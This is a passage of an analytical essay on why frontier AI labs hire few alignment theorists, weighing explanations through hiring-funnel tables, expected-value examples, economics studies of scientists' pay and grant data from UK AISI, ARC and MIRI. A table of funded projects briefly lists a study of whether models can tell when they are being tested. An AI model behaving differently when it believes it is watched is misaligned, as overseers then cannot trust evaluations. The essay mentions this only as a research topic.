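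This is a reasonable starting assumption, but Ngo points out that people might build AGI without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it. Researchers also had clear feedback when building models, because they could measure whether a new model predicted text better than the last one. They have no comparable test of whether a system much more capable than they are will stay aligned.

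Part of the case for experiments is that they provide feedback. Marks thinks researchers overrate their ability to recognize progress through argument alone, and that practical applications help them tell real insights from illusory ones. Ngo replies that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that the field needs more curiosity about why models behave as they do. He praises several experimental projects for this curiosity, including early work at Anthropic on the internal circuits of neural networks, so his complaint is mostly about research that aims at quick practical success. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 post in the same debate, comes closer to a complaint about theory, arguing that the field gave up clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning the concepts that machine learning researchers already use.

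DeepMind's history shows that a lab can share a mistaken belief and later correct it. According to Ngo, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI around 2018 believed an AI would need a body, at least a simulated one. DeepMind therefore paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Then Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, argued that text already contains much of what people have learned from the world, and helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later admitted he hadn't expected training on human feedback to work so well.

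DeepMind changed its mind about language because a rival had visibly succeeded and one of the rival's researchers could explain how. Alignment theory has not yet had a success as visible as a chatbot, so if the labs are wrong about it, they may take longer than DeepMind did to correct the mistake.

### Two kinds of short horizon

A lab may neglect slow research because it has a product to ship. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* relays a Financial Times report, based on current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from exploratory research to improving ChatGPT. Researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executives' approval. Several senior people left, some over research priorities. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, denied that long-term work was losing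 out, saying that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects on long-term questions.

Even if the employees are right, their account doesn't show a bias against theory in particular. The teams they described as short of resources included those that built image and video generators, and that work is experimental. Theorists also need few computing credits, so a shortage should hurt them less than most other researchers. Competition for executives' approval is a more serious obstacle for theorists, because they may have nothing to show at the next review.

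A lab can also neglect slow research because it has concluded that powerful AI will arrive before the research is finished. If a lab were certain that powerful AI would arrive in three years, a theory programme that needed eight would be worthless for aligning that AI, however good the eventual theorems. Nobody is that certain, so a lab should estimate the programme's value over a range of arrival dates.

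Suppose the eight-year programme is worth 100 units if it finishes before powerful AI arrives and nothing otherwise, and a one-year programme of experiments is worth 20 on the same terms. Suppose also that powerful AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival within three years, the chance that powerful AI takes more than eight years is 0.5 to the power of 8/3, or about 16%. The table gives the expected value of each programme for three such forecasts.

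| Years until arrival is 50% likely | Eight-year theory programme | One-year experimental programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 33 | 17 |
| 10 | 57 | 19 |

The lab has no reason to prefer theory on the three-year forecast, even though the finished theory would be worth five times as much as the experiments. On the ten-year forecast, it should prefer theory by about three to one.

A lab whose managers must show results within a year would choose the experiments in every row. That choice would not be evidence of theory's value, because the date of the next product launch has no bearing on when AI becomes dangerous. But if a lab chooses experiments because of a sound forecast that AI will become dangerous in three years, theory is worth less to everyone, not only to the lab. Calling the lab biased would then be a mistake, because its reasoning fits the low-value explanation, at least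 for theory that takes eight years. The forecast does not reduce the value of a theorem that someone could prove in 18 months, or of a long programme that produces useful results along the way.

Labs that expect AI to do research have a further reason to put off theory. Anthropic's list of topics for its alignment team includes automated alignment research, which means building and aligning a system that can speed up the work. If AI systems could do theory ten times as fast as people in three years' time, they could complete the eight-year programme from scratch in just under ten months. If people started the programme now, the AI would need six months to do the remaining five years' work, so three years of human effort would have saved less than four months. Those months could still be decisive if the danger came quickly, and someone who understands the theory would have to judge whether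 the AI had got it right.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution about rejecting long research programmes because AGI seems close. Ngo recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which Jan Leike argued that AGI was about six years away. Hardly anyone there agreed except Shane Legg. Ngo considers Leike closer to the truth than his critics, because AI advanced faster than almost anyone had expected, but the date was too early. An eight-year theory programme that began in 2019 would end in 2027. If AGI arrives after that, rejecting the programme because of the six-year forecast would have been too hasty.

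Incentives can also affect forecasts. The belief that AGI is close and that someone else will build it anyway is convenient for a company that wants to build it first. A lab's forecast that AGI is close may be partly a conclusion from evidence and partly an excuse. An outsider would have to examine the reasons for the forecast to judge how much it is of each, since the lab's hiring would look the same either way.

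### Sound priorities or easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there than in the park where he lost them. One reviewer replies that much of this is "correct prioritization by tractability", but accepts that people at labs have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

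The reply rests on a calculation that any research manager makes. If a hard problem is ten times as important as an easy one, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving the hard problem and a 20% chance of solving the easy one, then a year on the easy problem has twice the expected value, and a researcher can prefer it without flinching from the hard one.

But the calculation assumes that solving the easy problem helps. Wentworth thinks most of the field's work does nothing about the obstacles likely to decide whether humanity survives. If he is right, a 20% chance of solving an easy problem may be worth nothing. He assumes this in the essay and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The essay therefore explains how a field could drift toward easy problems, but it offers little reason to think they are the wrong ones. Readers who use it as evidence that labs undervalue theory are already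 assuming that conclusion.

Experimental work isn't necessarily work on easy problems. Wentworth says that theorists aren't the only people who make headway on the hard ones. Theorists can also drift toward easy problems, for example by proving results about a simplified agent because the proofs are manageable.

### Motives on both sides

If money and status can lead experimenters to believe in experiments, other rewards can lead theorists to believe in theory. Theorists have spent years acquiring skills that lose much of their value if alignment turns out to be an engineering problem. Many enjoy mathematics, and some probably like to think they are among the few facing the real difficulty. Their theories are also hard to prove wrong when they concern systems that don't exist yet. The reviewer who defends tractability thinks Wentworth's essay is mostly a complaint that other researchers don't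 share his taste for physics-like approaches. Ngo, who now favours agent foundations, agrees that readers should be more sceptical of him because he criticizes the labs after gaining money and prestige at OpenAI.

A reader who doubts only one side's motives will change their estimate without learning anything about alignment. Suppose lab researchers' preference for experiments is evidence against theory being valuable, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and outside theorists' preference for theory is equally strong evidence that it is valuable. A reader who starts at 50% and counts both stays at 50%. Dismissing the lab researchers as self-interested while taking the theorists at their word moves the reader to 67%, and doing the reverse moves the reader to 33%.

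Wentworth's claim is especially hard to test because he writes that someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find a rationalization, and will quickly find another if talked out of the first. On that view, a good reason for doing experiments looks the same as an excuse. He apologizes in advance to the researchers he describes and admits that, from their perspective, he is being very unfair.

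The motives needn't be equally strong, however, and money mostly favors capabilities research. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague research group studies complex systems of agents, writes in a comment under Ngo's essay that in early 2023 the group noticed some fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable. It chose not to publish them and continued with theory, including work on agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since 2026. Kulveit thinks that pursuing the capabilities ideas might have made the group's members richer and more famous. Theorists who turn down that kind of reward have shown that they believe in their work, though they may still be wrong about it.

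## Which candidates reach a job offer

Jan Kulveit's group in Prague kept working on theory and then had trouble keeping staff. A researcher who gives up theory at that stage won't apply to a lab as a theorist, however much the lab values theory. The supply explanation attributes the hiring pattern to the loss of candidates both before they apply and during recruitment.

### Alice and Bob

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical work on AI governance. Bob spends those months on AI debate. He produces some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he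 stays. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about the problems most likely to decide humanity's survival, but funders keep paying Bob because they can easily see that he has results and can hardly measure what they are worth.

Differences in who keeps their funding compound each year. Suppose 100 people start out like Alice and 100 like Bob, and each year funders drop everyone who has no results to show. If 40% of the Alices and 80% of the Bobs have results each year, about 6 Alices and 51 Bobs remain after three years. A lab with no preference between them would still hire about eight Bobs for every Alice.

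Wentworth's story is about hard and easy problems, which don't correspond exactly to theory and experiment. It applies to theorists to the extent that their work takes longer to produce visible results. Similarly, yams and colleagues found that connectors, the conceptual thinkers, often need a long time before they do useful work, because they have to absorb and argue through many different models of the problem. Iterators, the experimenters, can help a team almost from the start.

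Alice's departure may also be evidence about theory itself. If an able person works on a problem for months and finds no way to start, the next person may add little either. This is roughly what the low-value explanation predicts. Wentworth replies that the field has recruited the wrong people. He blames effective altruism student clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that physicists who understand them tend to see ways to start. He has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

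If he is right, enough people want to work on theory, but too few of them are suitable. His evidence is mostly his own experience, however. He reports that many people at ILIAD, a theory conference, were making progress, but he names no results. One reviewer also says he gets the technical background of MATS participants wrong.

### People who don't apply

Some researchers refuse to work for a frontier lab on moral grounds. The title of a February 2024 essay about jobs at AGI labs, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, sums up their position. A common argument is that safety research improves a lab's products and gives the lab an excuse to keep building more powerful models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), a piece of career advice, is less categorical, answering that "it's complicated" and depends on the job, the company and the person.

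Moral objections to working at the labs reduce the share of theorists among applicants only if theorists refuse to apply more often than experimenters do. They may well, since someone who thinks alignment depends on theory that doesn't exist yet has a strong reason to object to companies building AI without it. But critics of the labs also urge software engineers not to work there, and nobody seems to have counted refusals in either group.

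Other people stay away because they want to choose their own questions. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team in January 2025, lists being "close to the action" among the advantages and less intellectual freedom among the drawbacks. An experimenter who wants access to the best models may find this a good trade, but a theorist gives up the same freedom for less benefit.

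### What scientists give up for freedom

Economists have tried to put a price on this preference in other fields. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern studied whether researchers accept lower pay from employers that let them work more like academics. He compared offers that the same person received at about the same time. Comparing the salaries of different people would be misleading, because the most able researchers can often get both more money and more freedom.

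According to Williams's lecture notes *Scientific workforce* (2015), Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term post. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, and together they had 164. For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

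When Stern compared all the offers without accounting for who had received them, the science-oriented jobs seemed to pay very slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared each person's own offers, the science-oriented jobs paid about 17% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale). A biologist offered $100,000 by an employer that controlled the research closely would get about $83,000 from one that left more freedom. The result was similar when Stern excluded academic jobs. Jobs that let researchers choose their own projects also tended to pay less.

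The sample was small, and the biologists may have wanted to publish mainly to get a better job later. The preference also varies widely between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability or trained at top institutions wanted more pay in return for giving it up.

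People with different preferences also tend to seek different employers. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about academic values and more about salary, resources and practical development than students who preferred universities. A company's applicants therefore differ from other researchers before the company chooses anyone, and some of the best researchers could be missing from them. Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists for *The Price of Silence* and concluded that a firm that bans publishing can save money by hiring people who don't mind the ban, but may end up with a less able staff.

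None of these studies was about AI, and the labs do publish a lot of their alignment research. For a theorist considering a lab, control over the choice of question probably matters more than permission to publish. A model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), which Williams also describes, deals with that kind of control. In the model, universities let scientists choose their research strategy, while firms can impose one. If a university pays a wage *R*, a firm has to pay

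*R* + (1 − *α*)*z*

where *α* is the probability that the scientist would have chosen the firm's preferred work anyway, and *z* is the extra pay that makes up for having to do something else.

Suppose *R* is $200,000 and *z* is $100,000. An experimenter who would choose the lab's work 90% of the time costs $210,000, and a theorist who would choose it only 20% of the time costs $280,000. The $70,000 difference could put off a university or a small company, but hardly a lab that advertises alignment jobs at up to $445,000. The lab could also avoid the extra cost by letting the theorist do theory. A taste for freedom therefore explains the absence of theorists who wouldn't give it up at any realistic price, but it explains the absence of other theorists only if labs think those theorists aren't worth the extra pay or the freedom.

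### Recognizing a good theorist

A theorist who does apply has to convince the lab, and conceptual ability is hard to demonstrate. yams and colleagues found it relatively easy to identify good Iterators. The better Iterator is the postdoc who has produced many more papers or code contributions of equal quality in the same time in academia, or the applicant who gets the same score on a timed programming test but finishes faster. A few interviewees thought that such tests, or measures of general intelligence, would identify Connectors too. Most disagreed and preferred weeks of conversation. Often nobody notices a Connector's potential until the person is already contributing to the field or regularly talking with people in it.

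Suppose a lab considers 100 would-be Iterators and 100 would-be Connectors. Ten in each group are excellent, and an excellent Iterator is as valuable as an excellent Connector. The lab hires only candidates it thinks have at least a 40% chance of being excellent.

| Method | Excellent candidates who pass | Others who pass | Chance that someone who passes is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed test for Iterators | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% |
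| Short interview for Connectors | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 18% |
| Weeks of conversation with Connectors | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 62% |

With the test and the short interview, the lab hires Iterators but no Connectors, although it values both equally and the same number of excellent candidates of each type applied. Longer conversations would solve the problem, but if they take 20 hours of senior researchers' time per candidate, assessing all 100 would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

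Many safety organizations are shortest on senior researchers' time. According to MATS Research, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations that can't risk a hiring mistake become extremely selective. They prefer people who need little supervision, which is one reason they rely so heavily on colleagues' recommendations. Ordinary academic references don't help much because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mathematician from outside the field is unlikely to know anyone whose recommendation would count.

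Trial periods might not help theorists much either. Some organizations told MATS Research that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. An experimenter can finish something in four weeks, but a theorist may still be working out what to prove.

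Theorists who approach a lab informally can run into the same shortage of time. The essay against safety research at labs describes a lab researcher who offered to read its author's long outline on the problem of controlling AGI and perhaps share it with colleagues. The researcher asked for a reminder and got one but never replied, so nobody at the lab found out whether the outline was any good.

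### A coding interview

The last obstacle is the lab's formal tests. Suppose 90 experimenters and 10 theorists apply, all of them strong alignment researchers, and a theorist would do as much for alignment as an experimenter. The lab gives everyone the same coding interview and hires all who pass. If 80% of the experimenters and 20% of the theorists pass, it hires 72 experimenters and two theorists. That is 36 experimenters for every theorist, up from nine among the applicants, because experimenters are four times as likely to pass.

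Losses at different stages multiply. If half of the theorists had refused to apply, the lab would have hired only one, and the ratio would have been 72 to 1. An outsider who saw only the recruits might think the lab had decided theorists were nearly useless, even though it had never compared the value of the two kinds of work.

The result depends on the theorists' pass rate. The 20% figure is for people who have spent years on proofs and little time on software. Most Connectors can run experiments, so they would pass more often. At a pass rate of 60%, the lab would hire six of the 10, and the ratio would be 12 to 1. AI coding agents, which Google DeepMind allows in its engineering interviews, could raise the rate further by writing the code for weaker programmers. They could also hurt those programmers' chances. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers get much more out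 of these tools because they notice when the AI has designed something badly, whereas beginners tend to accept what it produces.

A coding interview is a sensible test for anyone who will work in a lab's codebase, but it mostly measures the wrong skills for someone who would spend the day on proofs. A lab that uses it for every alignment job may have overlooked this, or may not plan to hire anyone to work on proofs full-time.

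### Could the labs fix this?

The labs could remove many of these obstacles if they wanted to, which seriously weakens the supply explanation. They could drop the coding interview for theorists or teach them to program. According to yams and colleagues, turning someone from outside AI safety into a useful Iterator can take six months or more. At the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement, six months' pay for the eight theorists who failed the coding interview in the example would come to $1.26 million. A lab that thought good theorists were scarce and valuable would hardly refuse to pay that. OpenAI brought in Scott Aaronson to do theory, so labs can make room for a theorist when they are sure they want one.

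If a lab keeps such a filter for years, it has probably judged that the theorists it excludes aren't worth the trouble of changing the filter. The hiring pattern is then some evidence of what the lab thinks of theory. But the judgement would be about how much another theorist would add to the lab, and the capture and bottleneck explanations show why that could be little even if theory were very valuable to the world. The lab may also never have made the judgement, since it rarely learns what a rejected theorist could have done.

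Money helps less with recognition than with coding. A lab can't quickly hire more of the senior researchers who can judge conceptual work, but it could use the ones it has more efficiently. One person interviewed by yams and colleagues advised MATS, if it wanted Connectors, to interview everyone who passed an initial screen, and thought this would be cheaper and more accurate than tests. In the table's example, holding long conversations only with the 33 would-be Connectors who passed the short interview would take 660 hours instead of 2,000.

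A simple shortage of applicants also looks unlikely. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, but few organizations wanted to hire any. They suspected the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, who might not be able to refine their ideas or lead a team. The supply explanation therefore works only if good theorists are rare or hard to identify among the applicants.

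Employers with a shortage usually complain about it. In a comment under the same report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were the team's most important hiring need and that the role had been hard to fill. Few of the people MATS interviewed seem to have said the same of Connectors. One of the report's authors recalled that many of them asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That is 25 to 50 Iterators for each Connector before any candidate is screened. A lab with such preferences could reach the coding example's ratio of 36 to 1 even if its tests were perfectly fair.

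These requests are an imperfect measure of need. Another commenter compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Each organization may need only one, but who that person is may still matter enormously. Employers may also have stopped asking for Connectors because they can't tell good ones from bad ones, even if they still need them.

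The supply of theorists can also follow the labs' demand for them. The MATS report of 2024 reported few opportunities for theoretical work unconnected to current AI methods, and students can see this too. A gifted mathematician who wants to work on alignment therefore has good reason to learn machine learning instead. A few years later the labs will correctly say that few theorists apply, but their own earlier hiring will have partly caused the shortage. We would still need to know why the labs wanted so few theorists when those students were choosing what to study.

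## What employers and funders outside the labs choose

Non-profits, universities and governments also employ or fund alignment researchers, and most of them have no AI model to sell, so they can serve as a comparison group for the labs. If they hire or fund theorists and the labs don't, the cause is probably something peculiar to the labs, such as a small private return on theory or a wish to keep racing. If they avoid theorists too, the low-value and bottleneck explanations become more likely. So does the supply explanation, because a charity would probably find good theorists as hard to recognize as a company does.

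### One big idea per organization

When yams and colleagues asked about staffing in 2024, non-profits that did technical safety research wanted much the same people as the labs. Those with fewer than ten full-time staff gave priority to Iterators, then machine learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 gave priority to Amplifiers, then Iterators. Neither group listed Connectors as a priority. The larger non-profits wanted Amplifiers because an organization approaching 20 people needs managers.

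The small organizations had a particular reason for this. Most of them began when one Connector had an idea and recruited a team to pursue it, so a second Connector would mainly bring a second idea. Suppose 20 non-profits each consist of a founding Connector and seven experimenters. One in eight of their staff is a Connector, and none of the organizations would exist without one, but all their vacancies are for experimenters. Demand for more Connectors would show up as new organizations, whose needs yams and colleagues deliberately said little about.

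So the bottleneck explanation can apply to employers that don't sell anything. It applies only partly to the labs, which are large enough to pursue several ideas at once.

Several growing non-profits looking for an Amplifier with good research judgement had noticed that people with vision and taste tend to be worse at compromise. So they preferred applicants with strong social skills to those with strong opinions about AI safety strategy, who might not get along with the existing leadership. An employer can therefore pass over conceptual thinkers without a commercial motive, because it expects them to be difficult colleagues.

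The survey's scope also affects its results, because yams and colleagues defined technical AI safety as research on current and future AI technology, and in practice they favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments. An institute that studied only idealized agents fell largely outside that definition. The finding that non-profits want few conceptual thinkers therefore partly reflects which non-profits yams and colleagues had in mind.

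Two advertisements from the spring of 2026 show how much non-profits can differ. In *Research Lead* (2026), FAR.AI, in Berkeley, wanted someone to develop a research agenda, lead a team and help direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers, while staying hands-on enough to write code and run experiments. FAR.AI considers publications useful but judges its work by whether labs and governments change how they act. It doesn't sell a chatbot, but it needs the labs to adopt its results, so it has a reason to prefer work that they can use soon.

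Timaeus, another non-profit, was recruiting three research scientists and one research engineer to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems such as neural networks learn, to alignment. Applicants didn't need to know the theory in depth. Timaeus uses it to study the internal structure of neural networks, so even its theorists work closely with actual models.

### Grant-makers and universities

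Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on the few research directions that already looked promising, and fewer speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that these funders would rather researchers work like Iterators than like Connectors.

A charitable funder keeps none of the commercial benefit of research and has no product to launch, so neither commercial returns nor a release date can explain this preference for existing agendas. Low value can explain it if the funders have examined the new agendas and found them poor. But they may also find it hard to tell which of many unfamiliar ideas will prove useful. A proposal within an existing agenda is easier to judge because funders can compare it with earlier results. In that case, the funders have the same problem as a lab that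 can't recognize a good theorist in a short interview.

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, has also asked for experimental work. It invited proposals for machine learning research in areas it had listed with its technical advisers. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that in April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for such projects, including interpretability research at several universities. A specialist in idealized agents would have had little reason to apply. But the call shows only that Open Philanthropy wanted more experimental work, and it could support theory through other grants.

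Academics told yams and colleagues that they too mainly needed Iterators, but they rated Connectors more highly than the labs or small non-profits did. They especially valued research that links today's language models to older concepts in AI. Labs mainly study the design behind these models, while academics treat it as one of several approaches worth studying, so they have more use for people who can connect one approach with another.

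Their preference may also reflect what universities can afford. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Universities can't give experimenters anything near that much computing, but they can provide nearly everything a theorist needs. A university could therefore favour conceptual work more than a lab does, even if both agreed on what the work was worth to the world.

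### The British government's fund

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a public body paying for theory. The institute invited proposals in several highly theoretical fields, although its mission, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. In complexity theory, for example, researchers might ask when a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one and when such supervision is provably impossible.

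UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first funding round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60, or about 7.5% of applications. A theoretical proposal could easily have scored badly on actionability, since a proof may have no immediate use.

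The number of applications is evidence against a simple shortage of theorists. The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economic theorists who could take up alignment without leaving their universities. Researchers like them may never apply to a lab. A shortage of theorists who want to work at a lab is therefore more plausible than a shortage of theorists willing to work on alignment.

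Announcements by the institute and the recipients describe six of the 60 projects, which give a rough idea of how much of the portfolio is theory. The institute describes three to illustrate the range, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, describes the sixth.

| Project | What the researchers plan to do | Alignment theory? |
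|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Use the economics of rules and incentives to model how AI adapts to users and what it should remember or forget | Yes |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Build a general model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Yes |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Study what data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
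| Precision optimisation | Test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution | Partly |
| Scientist AI | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Mostly not |
| Test awareness | Study whether models can tell when someone is testing them | No |

Two of the six projects are clearly theory, and two more would count under a generous definition. That suggests theory's share is between one-third and two-thirds, but six projects are far too few to be confident. Two out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 78% even if the projects were a random sample, and they aren't, since the institute picked three of them for variety.

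If one-third of the £27 million went to theory, that would be £9 million, or about $12 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects of all kinds in 2024. One round of the British fund may have put as much into theory as Open Philanthropy put into the whole subject that year. This comparison somewhat overstates the British fund's annual spending, because some of its grants cover more than one year, such as the two-year grant to the ELLIS Institute.

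The fund's purpose limits what we can infer from its choices. In its introduction to the research areas, UK AISI writes that it deliberately focused on those it thinks the AI safety community underrates. This informed judgment supports the view that theory is worth more at the margin than the field has been paying for it, which is evidence against the low-value explanation, at least for the areas chosen. But a funder that looks for gaps will find many in theory if the labs do little of it. If the labs had employed only mathematicians, UK AISI might have funded experiments instead.

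The fund's advisers also have their own preferences. On UK AISI's page about them, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln argues that alignment needs provable guarantees because a solution has to withstand optimization pressure, meaning a system's own search for ways around it. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, also favours such guarantees, because AI is an attractive target for attackers. They may well be right, but a fund advised by theorists could favour theory for the same reason that a lab full of experimenters favours experiments. But the advisers also include Buck Shlegeris, whose non-profit, Redwood Research, is known for experimental work on AI control.

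The promised second round has not opened. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said it would open that summer, and in March the UK AISI website still said this was expected. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it said the institute was expected to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but disappointment with theory is improbable, since researchers who won grants in February had had only a few months to produce anything. A theorist who planned a career around this money would still have found it less dependable than a salary.

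### A growing theory group and one that gave up

ARC, the non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, shows that an organization can survive by doing theoretical research. It has eight staff and takes the most theoretical approach among dozens of independent safety groups, according to the Romanian news outlet Antena 3, which was relaying a New York Times report from late 2026. ARC starts from the idea that if a coin lands the same way up 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. Its researchers want a mathematical way to find the reasons for a model's behaviour in its parameters.

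One of them is Mike Winer, who gave up a promising career in physics to join in 2024. He puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, the chance that most people die as a result at 22%, and the chance that ARC helps to prevent the catastrophe at 1%. In the earlier example, a lab worth $500 billion would gain from hiring any theorist who lowered its risk by one in 500,000 a year. Suppose Winer's 1% means that ARC's work lowers the risk by one percentage point, and that eight people share the credit equally over five years. Each then lowers it by one in 4,000 a year, which would be worth $125 million a year to that lab.

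A lab that believed this would have good reason to bid for ARC's entire staff. Winer's estimate is little more than a guess about his own employer, and professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%. But even if he overstates each person's effect a hundredfold, the lab would still gain slightly more than it spent at $1 million a year. The labs' managers probably put the chance of success much lower than he does. They could also doubt that another theorist would add as much as each of the first eight, or prefer to let someone else pay.

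ARC's small size doesn't settle which side is right. An earlier ARC hiring post lists three permanent members on its theory team, so the team has grown, but slowly. How ARC recruits may be one reason. According to a later ARC hiring page, most members first come as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and applicants for an immediate permanent job must meet a much higher standard. This lets ARC closely assess people whose ability is hard to test, but a small team can supervise only a few visitors at once. Lack of money would also keep ARC small, however good its theorems were.

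Headcount may be a poor measure of theoretical work. While ChatGPT spent more than two hours on one of Winer's conjectures, he worked on another problem at the whiteboard and supervised eight AI agents doing research for him. The work is also not purely theoretical. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, most of the projects ARC supervises for trainees are mainly theoretical, but a few involve writing and testing the proposed algorithms.

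An organization founded to do theory will hire theorists, so ARC's hiring is weak evidence of theory's value. A decision to stop doing theory would be stronger evidence. MIRI, which had no product to sell, wound down its research on agent foundations in 2024. It gave its main reasons in a strategy update that January. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it had found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than expected. It therefore put policy and communication ahead of research.

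MIRI had a strong incentive to keep believing in its own programme, so its retreat is stronger evidence against theory than a lab's failure to hire a theorist. But MIRI retreated because it thought theory would take too long, and even a correct theory can arrive too late. If it had concluded that experiments would succeed where theory had failed, it might have replaced its theorists with a large team of experimenters, but it did not. Its decision supports the view that slow theory has little value, but not the labs' preference for experiments.

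MIRI's retreat was also the decision of a single organization. A group can fail at a sound programme because it is badly run or pays too little attention to earlier research. If other researchers gave up because they took MIRI's retreat as a verdict on the whole approach, their departures add little further evidence.

### Shared money, friends and opinions

The non-profits are less separate from the labs than a comparison group should be. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In their 2024 report, yams and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy among other donors, so the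 same funder supported both the survey and much of the field it described.

If 20 non-profits all hire experimenters because the same grant-maker asked for experiments, their choices mainly reflect the grant-maker's opinion. A donor may instead back the best people and let them choose their research. But the funders interviewed in 2024 said they wanted proposals on existing agendas, which suggests that they influence the choice of research.

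People move between the two groups too. The founder and several researchers of the non-profit METR came from frontier labs. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at the labs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A theorist from outside this community may therefore have as much trouble getting noticed by a non-profit as by a lab.

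The labs' preferences may also influence funders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and considers mechanistic interpretability misguided, blames the recent surge of interest in the field on the views of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, outside grants in that field partly reflect Anthropic's priorities.

Even the British fund gets some of its money from industry. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. But the fund draws on more academics from outside the AI safety community than most of the non-profits do, and several of its grants went to people known for their work in other subjects.

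The outside bodies closest to the labs tend to share the labs' preference for experimenters, while universities and the British fund, which are further away, give more room to theory. This pattern could reflect groupthink, or it could mean that the people closest to the models are the best judges of what helps. It is hard to blame commercial motives alone, because small non-profits and charitable funders without products showed much the same preference.

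## What each explanation predicts

The choices of employers inside and outside the labs fit more than one of the five explanations. To tell them apart, we need observations that should differ depending on which explanation is right.

### Five observations

Each table cell shows what we would expect to see if the explanation in its row were the main reason for the labs' hiring. "Fits" and "mixed" describe how well the evidence so far agrees with that prediction, and "open" means someone still has to check it.

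| Explanation | Do labs pay outsiders for theory? | Do bodies without products hire theorists? | Do theorists on a lab's staff stay on theory? | Do labs use published theory? | Does theory hiring rise when experiments become cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | Rarely, except for goodwill (mixed) | Few do (mixed) | No (open) | Hardly (mixed) | No (open) |
| Capture | Small sums, ideally shared (fits) | Yes (mixed) | Only on theory the lab can keep to itself (open) | Yes, because it is free (mixed) | No, unless theory starts to pay (open) |
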